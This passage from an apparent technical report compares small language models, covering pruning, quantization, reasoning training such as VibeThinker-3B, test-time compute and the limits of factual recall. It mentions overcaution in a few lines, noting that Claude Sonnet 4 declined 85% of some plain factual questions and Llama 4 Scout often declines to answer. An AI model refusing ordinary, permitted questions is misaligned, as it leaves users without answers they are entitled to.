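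The 8-billion-parameter Minitron needed 1/40 as many training tokens as NVIDIA's previous 8-billion-parameter model. According to a summary in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), retraining takes less than 3% of the original pretraining data, and the pruned models score up to 16% higher on MMLU than models of equal size trained from scratch. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the large model, as claims about the efficiency of distillation often do. Small models from other developers could perform about as well as Minitron. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Minitron 4B scored 75.0 and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 75.2.

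NVIDIA next applied the recipe to other companies' models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two 4-billion-parameter models made from Llama 3.1 8B, one by width pruning and one by depth pruning, and an 8-billion-parameter model made from Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model. In NVIDIA's tests, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every open model of similar size on common benchmarks. In August 2025, NVIDIA used the same approach to reduce its own 12-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2. Bielik-Minitron-7B, a version for Polish, followed in March 2026.

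Von Rad and colleagues put the compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B through the same tests, which makes it possible to compare the methods directly:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | File size | Tokens per second | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 15.0 GB | 41,500 | 61.4% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 5.4 GB | 38,200 | 61.2% | 73.3% | 22.0% |
| Half the weights set to zero, Wanda | 15.0 GB | 42,300 | 40.6% | 19.5% | 7.6% |
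| Minitron, half the width | 8.5 GB | 68,600 | 58.0% | 51.6% | 12.4% |
| Minitron, half the depth | 8.5 GB | 78,600 | 60.9% | 30.0% | 5.6% |

The 4-bit model is smaller than either Minitron and scores higher on all three tests. It took 17 minutes to make, while the researchers estimate that each Minitron took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster. The Minitron models are much faster on a busy server because they do about half as much arithmetic per token. Some of their losses in mathematics may come from a lack of post-training, since NVIDIA released them as base models and the original model is tuned to follow instructions. A developer can also quantize a pruned model.

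### Whether compressed models are denser

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared five models made by pruning or distillation with their larger originals and found that four had a lower capability density (the size of reference model that would score as well, divided by actual size). Pruning should raise density if it removes only the parameters that contribute least. But Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and the 4-billion-parameter Minitron were all less dense than Llama 3.1 8B, from which they were made. Gemma 2 2B was also less dense than its teacher, Gemma 2 27B. Only Gemma 2 9B, which Google distilled without pruning, was denser than its larger original.

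Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers don't train compressed models for long enough. The Gemma models fit this explanation, since Google trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter one on 2 trillion. The explanation fits the Llama models less well, because Meta trained both Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens after pruning, more than Google used for Gemma 2 9B, and they were still less dense than the original Llama 3.1 8B. It may be hard to improve on the density of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained on 15 trillion tokens.

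A newer method, Low-Rank Clone (2025), has had mixed results. It uses trained projections to compress a large model's weights into narrower layers instead of cutting parts out. Its developers made a 4-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-7B with 20 billion tokens, a tenth of the number von Rad and colleagues list for Minitron. In their tests, the smaller model kept about 92% of the original's knowledge score but only 57% of its reasoning score, and the MATH-500 score fell from 75.6% to 15.8%.

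Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, which is the same size as the Low-Rank Clone model, on 36 trillion tokens. It scored 73.0% on MMLU in Alibaba's own tests, while von Rad and colleagues measured 64.5% for the Low-Rank Clone model. The two tests may have used different prompts, and Qwen3 also had better data. Still, a developer who wants the best possible 4-billion-parameter model and can afford a full training run seems to do better with that than with brief retraining after compression.

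### Capability per byte

Compression improves capability per byte much more than capability per parameter. At 3 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' tests takes about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. It scored 71.3 on average, compared with 63.3 for the smaller model, and 52% on programming problems, compared with 35%. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 3 or 4 bits is therefore usually a better choice than a smaller one at 16. However, the 32-billion-parameter model will be slower when many people use it at once, because it does more than four times as much arithmetic per token.

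This gain is also limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory by at most a factor of four. That equals two doublings of density, or about seven months of progress at the densing law's claimed rate. The measured losses at 3 bits and below suggest there isn't much more to gain from rounding finished models.

Quantization shrinks old models as well as new ones. An old 70-billion-parameter model also goes from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and it may well lose less capability than a newer, smaller model because it is larger and had less training per parameter.

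## Reasoning training and longer answers

A model with 3 billion parameters does about 6 billion operations for each token, however hard the question is. It can do more computation on a question only by writing more tokens. Developers therefore train small models to reason at length before they answer, or let them attempt a problem several times and choose among the results. With these methods, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters have matched the contest mathematics scores of models hundreds of times larger. But the longer answers use up some, and sometimes all, of the compute that the smaller size saves.

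### Rewards for checkable answers

A long chain of reasoning helps because each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next one. The model can record an intermediate result, try a second method, or find a contradiction and go back. Reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more common by rewarding attempts that end in the right answer. This works best on problems whose answers software can check.

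In a common version called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems that the model solves some of the time are therefore the most useful for training.

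### How Sina Weibo trained VibeThinker

The Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo has taken this kind of training furthest in very small models. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe its first attempt, VibeThinker-1.5B, in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. Post-training raised the model's score from 6.7% to 80.3% on AIME 2024 and from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025. The original DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% and 70.0% on the same tests. The company puts the training cost at $7,800, which can't plausibly include pretraining the base model or training any teachers.

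*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which the company released in June 2026. The developers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model specialized in code, and first trained it on solutions written by stronger models. Those models solved each problem several times, and the developers kept different correct methods instead of a single best one. They removed problems whose wording overlapped with the tests, though this filter can miss paraphrases. They trained the new model for five passes through the whole collection, which also included science, conversation and instructions, and then for two passes through a harder subset. The subset contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

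During this stage, the developers used *Pass@K*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts, to pick the saved version of the model with the most varied correct solutions in each subject. They then merged the parameters of these versions into one model. This variety gives the next stage, reinforcement learning, more good solutions to reward.

Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on code, then on science. The developers left out problems that the model always or never solved. They gave each remaining problem a weight based on p, the share of attempts that were right:

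weight = exp(−γ × [p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)]).

If γ is 1, for example, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.88 for a problem it solves a quarter of the time and to 0.73 for one it solves an eighth of the time.

The larger model could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt from the start. The developers had begun VibeThinker-1.5B with a limit of 16,000 and later raised it to 32,000. When they tried a similar approach on the larger model, the early cut-offs trained it to reason too briefly, and raising the limit later did not fully correct this.

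A second round of mathematics training shifted some of the reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones. For example, three correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would earn rewards of 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. Their average reward stays at 1, so the model still gains nothing from a short wrong answer.

Training a model on one subject can weaken its performance on another, so the developers next collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and fine-tuned a single model on them. They favored solutions to which this model still assigned a fairly low probability, because training on those would improve it more. A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions. Software checked requirements such as format and word order, and another model graded the open-ended answers.

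Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers didn't test the effect of removing each stage and haven't disclosed the total GPU time. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from the teachers' solutions.

### VibeThinker-3B's scores

All the scores in this table come from developers. Xu and colleagues measured VibeThinker-3B themselves and took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so test conditions may differ.

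| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5 397B | DeepSeek V3.2, 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (student mathematics contest) | 89.3 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 90.2 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| OJBench (competitive programming) | 38.6 | 23.5 | – | 48.4 |
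| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 74.5 | 59.2 | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 82.4 |

IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence than AIME that a small model matches a larger one, because it has 400 problems instead of 30. VibeThinker-3B comes within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on it, with less than 1/200 as many parameters. VibeThinker-3B trails by almost 10 points on OJBench and by 12 on GPQA Diamond.

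The developers also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed, or 96.1%, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 96.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The submissions were four attempts at each of 32 problems, although The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes them as 128 problems. Chance therefore affects the result more than it would with 128 separate problems. Four of the five failures came in the same contest.

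These problems were new, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result. But models rank very differently in these contests than on other programming tests. Only 76.6% of submissions from the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 passed, yet it leads VibeThinker-3B by 5 points on LiveCodeBench and 16 on OJBench.

Independent evidence is thin and mostly informal. On WeiboAI's page for VibeThinker-3B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user reported testing it on 80 of the smaller ZebraLogic puzzles. It solved 54 (67.5%) at the first try. The score rose to about 85% after the user asked it to repair badly formatted answers and counted three unreadable ones as right. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-4B scored similarly, and the user concluded that VibeThinker-3B was nowhere near the frontier in logical reasoning.

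In another post, *I tested this model*, a user found the model much worse than Qwen3.5-4B at writing linear algebra code from research papers. The developers replied that they had concentrated on competitive programming. In *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, codingquark-personal reported excellent results on hard programming problems of the kind the model was trained for. These reports are anecdotes, but they suggest that the model is strong in its specialty and that this ability doesn't carry over well to nearby tasks.

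### The hypothesis that reasoning compresses

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their *Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis*. They argue that solving checkable problems depends on a few reusable skills, such as searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which fit into relatively few parameters. In their view, knowledge of the world consists of many separate facts and concepts, so a model needs many parameters to cover it. They don't claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general-purpose one.

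The hypothesis predicts the gap between VibeThinker-3B's mathematics and GPQA scores, but training may explain much of it. VibeThinker-3B scores 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2 on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B closes half of that gap with only about a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 81.9, almost level with DeepSeek. VibeThinker-3B started from a base model for code, and its post-training emphasized contest problems, so a low science score is unsurprising for a model of any size.

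The claim about reasoning also seems too broad. ZebraLogic puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, yet VibeThinker-3B did no better on them than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model was even more uneven, good at mathematics but very poor at these puzzles. If reasoning were a single compact skill, a model that has mastered olympiad problems should also do well on logic puzzles.

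A proper test would apply the same training to models of several sizes and compare how quickly mathematics and factual scores rise with size. The two VibeThinker models don't allow this comparison because the developers changed the recipe as well as the size. The score on HMMT 2025 rose from 50.4% to 89.3% between them, and either change could be responsible. If the reported scores hold up, 3 billion parameters are enough for contest mathematics at a very high level, but the scores don't establish that so few are enough for reasoning in general.

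### What a long answer costs

Xu and colleagues don't report how many tokens VibeThinker-3B writes per answer. In the ZebraLogic test it wrote about 7,000 per puzzle, including the repairs to its format. Harder problems take far more. When a user complained that the model often stopped before finishing its reasoning, WeiboAI replied that the reasoning was still rather long and suggested a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. The developers' description of the model, reproduced in TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B*, gives the same range for the hardest mathematics.

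The 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, which is too large to ignore when a small model writes long answers. Raschka lists 36 layers and a width of 2,048 for VibeThinker-3B, so each earlier token adds about 4 × 2,048 × 36, or 295,000, operations to the work of generating a new one. By the 20,000th token, these comparisons take as much arithmetic as the rest of the model's computation.

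The table compares this with two larger models: Qwen3.5 397B, which has 17 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 70 billion. The last two columns give the number of tokens each could write with the same compute. These numbers are slightly too high because they leave out the compute the larger models use to compare each token with earlier ones.

| VibeThinker-3B writes | Compute by 2N (FLOP) | With comparisons (FLOP) | Qwen3.5 397B could write | A dense 70B could write |
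|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 0.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,400 tokens | 350 tokens |
| 60,000 tokens | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁴ | 26,000 tokens | 6,400 tokens |
| 100,000 tokens | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 20.7 × 10¹⁴ | 61,000 tokens | 14,800 tokens |

On an easy puzzle, Qwen3.5 397B would have to finish within 1,400 tokens to use less compute than the small model. That leaves little room for reasoning, so the small model probably uses less. On a problem that takes VibeThinker-3B 60,000 tokens, the larger model uses less compute if it needs fewer than 26,000, which is an ordinary length for a large reasoning model. Inkling, for example, averaged about 25,000 tokens per task on the July Intelligence Index, which took about as much compute as a 100,000-token answer from VibeThinker-3B. The tasks are different, so this shows only that the two models can use similar amounts of compute. Among small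 models, Ling 3.0 Tiny uses less compute per token than MiniCPM5-2B, but its longer answers cancel out that advantage.

VibeThinker-3B's parameters take up only 6 GB at 16 bits, so it keeps its memory advantage however long its reasoning is. But long reasoning makes the user wait, since even a chip that reads 820 GB per second would need at least seven minutes to generate 60,000 tokens for one person.

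Accuracy affects the cost as well, because failed attempts also use compute. A fairer measure is

compute per solved problem = 2N × tokens per attempt / share of problems solved.

*SmartThinker* (2026) reports token counts and accuracy for versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student trained to reason more briefly. One version solved 80.3% of MATH-500 with an average of 1,897 tokens per attempt, or about 2,400 tokens per solved problem. On AIME 2025, it solved 21.7% with an average of 6,049 tokens, or about 28,000 per solved problem. By the 2N rule, that is about 7 × 10¹² operations per solved problem on MATH-500 and 84 × 10¹² on AIME 2025, the harder test.

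Even the higher figure is low. A model with 17 billion active parameters that solved 70% of AIME problems would have to average about 1,700 tokens per attempt to match it. However, the small model leaves nearly four-fifths of the problems unsolved, and someone who needs those answers still has to use a larger model.

### When more thinking or more attempts stop helping

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using more compute at answering time with using it for a larger model. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra compute at answering time let it outperform a model 14 times its size for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, the extra compute helped little, and a larger model worked better.

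Newer reasoning models still show diminishing returns from longer thinking. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on a set of hard problems at different limits on its thinking. The model Concise-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to leave out redundant steps.

| Limit on thinking | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| 8,000 tokens | 61.7% | 63.8% |
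| 16,000 tokens | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| 32,000 tokens | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| Up to 80,000 tokens | 75.7% | 73.7% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the token limit from 4,000 to 8,000 adds 5 points, while raising it from 32,000 to 80,000 adds only 2.5. On 100 such problems, the model would solve 57 with a 4,000-token limit, using at most 7,000 tokens per solved problem, including those spent on failed attempts. Raising the limit to 32,000 would add 16 or 17 solved problems, each requiring up to 170,000 extra tokens. The true figures are lower because many answers end before the limit. Cutting redundant steps helped Concise-9B at limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but left it two points behind Qwen3.5-9B when both had a higher limit.

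Training a model to write more does not reliably make it more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen3-4B for longer reasoning gave inconsistent gains. In its experiments, accuracy on the hardest problems, which the models tested solved at most a quarter of the time, barely changed even when the length of the reasoning changed a lot.

Making several separate attempts has different limits. If software can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts, using 32 times the compute of a single attempt. If the model never solves the problem, more attempts don't help. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the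 right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, extra attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues tried to improve on simple voting with claim-level reliability assessment. VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to a problem, lists five important claims from each and tries to refute them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. The weight is 1 if all five survive, 0.33 if four do and 0.08 if three do. The software adds up the weights for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, so one solution with no refuted claims slightly outweighs three with one refuted claim each.

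The method raised VibeThinker-3B's AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, a gain of less than one problem. Its IMO-AnswerBench score rose from 76.4 to 80.6, or about 17 more of the 400 problems, which brought it level with Qwen3.5 397B at 80.9. But generating 32 solutions with a 3-billion-parameter model takes as much arithmetic as generating one solution of the same length with a dense 96-billion-parameter model. That is 5.6 times as much as one solution from Qwen3.5 397B takes, even before the small model checks its claims.

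### Small models as agents

An agent's task has many steps, unlike a contest problem, which needs one right answer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 8%. A model can still finish the task if it recovers from its mistakes, but the smallest models seem to be bad at this.

Gumaan (2026) studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in *Feedback That Backfires*. Agent software normally records a failed command and its error message, then asks the model to continue. When the models chose among four possible next commands, their probability of choosing a particular command rose from 0.06 before it was tried to 0.54 after it failed. When the software always took the most probable token, the models produced that command word for word in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before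 it.

The main cause was that the command stayed in the text, where the models tended to copy it. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the command's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the text that had led to the mistake. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and ended the exact repeats, so better agent software can fix part of the problem without a larger model.

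Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. The tendency to copy weakened with size within that range, but the experiment can't show how much better large models do. Other results suggest that the weakness is greatest in models with only a few billion parameters. MiniCPM5-2B was far behind Qwen3.5 9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen3.5 27B outscored GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' agent tests.

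VibeThinker-3B also follows this pattern. Its developers didn't train it to use tools and advise against using it as a coding agent. A user who tried to add tool use by fine-tuning found the resulting model prone to overthinking, as described in *A masterpiece*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page.

Repeated failures also make retries less useful than they would be if attempts were independent. Gumaan cites a 2026 analysis by Yang of results on SWE-bench Verified, in which the fitted error rate was 7.1 times as high when the model's context still contained a failed attempt. Assuming independence overstated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points. Each failure also lengthens the record that the agent rereads at every later step, so a small model that repeats its mistakes uses extra computation at each of those steps.

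## Why factual knowledge does not shrink with reasoning

A reasoning model can often solve a problem it has never seen, because the answer follows from what the problem states. The year a particular college opened doesn't follow from anything else, so a model that hasn't stored it can't find it by reasoning longer. This is a reason to expect small models to stay behind large ones in factual recall even as they catch up in mathematics. So far they have stayed behind, though it is less certain that a shortage of parameters is the cause.

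### From bits to a minimum size

The argument for a limit has three premises:

1. Nobody can derive an arbitrary fact from other facts, so a model that recalls it must have stored it.
2. Storing the fact takes a minimum number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, to single it out from the alternatives.
3. Each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits.

A model that can hold c bits per parameter needs at least F × b/c parameters to recall F unrelated facts of b bits each.

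Reasoning can supply only a small part of a fact like an institution's founding year. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* takes the plausible range to be about 1500 to 2025. Choosing among some 500 years takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A model that has learned the history of the institution's country can narrow the range and save a bit or two, but it still has to store the other seven or eight. At 9 bits each, a hundred million such facts would take 900 million bits, which is 450 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

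The limit applies to everything a model can recall, so a tiny model trained on the answers to a single test could still pass it. The answers to 1,400 questions about founding years, for example, come to only 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters. Recall scores are therefore evidence about size only if the questions are a fair sample of a very large number of facts and haven't leaked into the training data.

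### How many bits a parameter holds

The best-known measurement comes from *Physics of Language Models* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two genders. Multiplying these numbers and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

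The researchers then measured the loss on the tokens that carry these details and ignored the filler around them. With the loss converted to bits, the knowledge a model has stored about each person is

47.6 − remaining loss on that person's details.

A model that only guesses among the possible values has a loss of 47.6 bits and has stored nothing, while one that always gives the right details has a loss of zero. The researchers added a similar term for the names, summed over all the people, and divided by the number of parameters.

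Researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models with somewhat more capacity than the data required learned nearly all of it. Depth and width made little difference, and even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits. After fine-tuning on questions, the models could also answer them, so they had done more than memorize sentences. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

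Morris and colleagues (2025), cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used a different method and found about 3.6 bits. The table shows what each figure implies for two models, including the number of invented people whose details would fit.

| Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 300 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 3 billion bits, 63 million people | 300 billion bits, 6.3 billion people |
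| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 6 billion bits, 126 million people | 600 billion bits, 12.6 billion people |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 10.8 billion bits, 227 million people | 1,080 billion bits, 22.7 billion people |

The larger model holds 100 times as much on any of these estimates, so the disagreement doesn't matter much for comparing models, though it would matter for working out a model's size from the number of facts it recalls.

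Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights of their trained models. At 8 bits the models kept all their knowledge, but at 4 bits their capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model at capacity therefore holds about 1 bit of knowledge per byte of memory at 16-bit precision, 2 at 8-bit and 1.4 at 4-bit. Ordinary models lose much less at 4 bits, only a point or two in the biography tests of Mekala and colleagues, which may mean they aren't close to capacity.

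### Recall across 93 open models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how closely a model's factual recall follows its size. Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, published it in April 2026 and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest ask for facts like the capital of Portugal. The harder ones mostly ask when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

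Li assigned the questions to tiers using six "landmark" models, from the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's overall score is the average of its scores in the seven tiers.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

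share correct = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91), and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. Most of the gain comes from the middle tiers. It is 30 points in tier 4 but only 7 in tier 1, where most models already do well, and 2 in tier 7, where almost all do badly.

The choice of questions probably strengthens the correlation. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark model had answered them correctly and a larger one hadn't. Many of those questions were probably ambiguous, but the rule also removes facts that a smaller model happened to learn. Most of the 93 models weren't used to select the questions, so the result isn't circular, but the true correlation may be somewhat weaker.

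*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) also found much the same relationship, using standard tests on 23 base models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Size accounted for 81% of the variation in factual recall but only about half in language skills such as grammar and word meaning. By the paper's fitted lines, a tenfold increase in size adds about 14 points to recall and 7 to language skill.

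Models of the same size still differ a lot in how much they recall. When Li estimated each model's size from its recall, using a line fitted to the other models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three. Llama 3.1 70B recalled about as much as a typical model roughly four times its size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like a model with 18 billion, possibly because it often declines to answer.

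Benjamin and Lawrence replicated the first version and found serious faults in it. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect answer keys, including a quarter of those about researchers, whose names often belonged to several people. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer. The software then raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Without that adjustment, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.82. In a reply to *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper and code in about four days, and that he had known the work was premature.

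The revised version drops the deduction and leaves out 89 flawed questions. The link between size and recall held after these changes, but the estimated sizes of closed models changed. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters in the first version, 1.5 trillion in the replication and 4.7 trillion in the revision, where the 90% range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

### Recall over time at a fixed size

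If developers were packing more facts into each parameter, newer models would recall more than older ones of the same size. Li tested this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date to the equation:

share correct = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months.

The estimate of β₂ is 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. If the densing law applied to these facts, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence varied the analysis of the first version in several ways, such as comparing models only within the same family, and always found a trend close to zero.

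Li's data rule out the densing law's pace for obscure facts, but the confidence interval is still consistent with much slower progress. In this fit, doubling a model's size adds 4.5 points. A gain of 0.13 points a month would therefore halve the size needed for a given score about every three years, and a gain of 0.33 points would do so about every 14 months.

Li made the same calculation for four well-known tests, using developers' published scores. One of them, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, and the other three are multiple-choice exams.

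| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size | Variation explained by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points | 69% |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points | 71% |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points | 90% |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 points | 91% |

The SimpleQA result fits the argument, but ten models are far too few to establish a trend. At the GPQA Diamond rate of 2 points a month, models of a fixed size would gain 24 points in a year, so that test can't mainly measure stored facts. VibeThinker-3B's 12-point deficit against DeepSeek V3.2 on it is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what 3 billion parameters can store.

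Some of the difference between results on the exams and on Li's questions may come from training models for the exams, rather than from any difference between reasoning and facts. Developers know that buyers look at GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much this kind of training can raise scores on such tests. Developers had no reason to train models for questions about obscure computer scientists.

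Refusals could also hide a gain, because a model that declines to answer scores zero even if it has stored the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, and Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower. If open models have also become more cautious, the flat trend understates what they have stored. However, the trend was still flat in the replication when wrong answers lost a point. That rule favors cautious models, so refusals probably aren't the main explanation.

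Li's data also show how much reasoning helps with recall. In 30 pairs of models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score in 18 and added 2.3 points on average, about as much as making the model 1.4 times as large. The benefit was largest in the middle tiers and vanished in tier 7. But DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, and its score in tier 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. It must have stored many facts that it didn't give when it answered at once, so reasoning can evidently help a model retrieve facts, though it can't add ones the model never stored.

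### Why total parameters matter more than active ones

A mixture-of-experts model can store facts in all of its parameters, not only in those active for a given token. If one expert stores a chemical constant and another stores a football result, the router can send each question to the expert with the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that dense models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as models with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, even though the models with experts used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If storage depended only on the parameters used for each token, the dense models would have stored about 11 times as much.

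Evidence from released models is weaker but consistent with this. In the revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters still predict recall better than active ones, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence note a smaller difference in the first version, whose estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.5 from the total count and 1.7 from the active count. The larger Qwen3.5 beat the dense 27-billion-parameter version on AA-Omniscience with more total parameters but fewer active ones.

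### The best 13-billion-parameter models

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best scores for recent 13-billion-parameter models are 94% on the hardest problems in MATH but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that knowledge-heavy tests still favor larger models.

Their equation predicts the logit of the best score from the logarithm of the parameter count and the date, and lets the effect of size differ between earlier and later models. For the latest models, the size coefficient is 0.76 on MATH and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Taking the logarithm as the natural one, these coefficients imply the following best scores:

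| Parameters | MATH, hardest problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 27% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 52% |
| 130 billion | 99% | 76% |

Going from 13 to 130 billion parameters adds 24 points on MMLU-Pro but only 5 on MATH, because the best 13-billion-parameter models already solve almost all the MATH problems. Going from 13 down to 1.3 billion lowers both scores by similar amounts, 25 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on MATH. The fit shows that 13 billion parameters are enough for this mathematics test, but not that mathematics in general depends less on size than knowledge does. Larger models might regain their lead on a harder contest.

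MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of stored facts, since the best score by a 13-billion-parameter model more than tripled over the years studied. A more informative comparison in the same study is between base models and the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute. The base models score close to the post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on MATH. Post-training, which includes training for reasoning, seems to add a lot to mathematical ability but little to knowledge.

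The 94% probably applies only to heavily trained models, since the study found little progress on MATH among models trained with little compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, which a 13-billion-parameter model reaches after about 13 trillion tokens, the estimated best score is 54%. That estimate pools older and newer models, while the 94% is for the latest date, where a fitted trend is least certain.

### Whether small models are full

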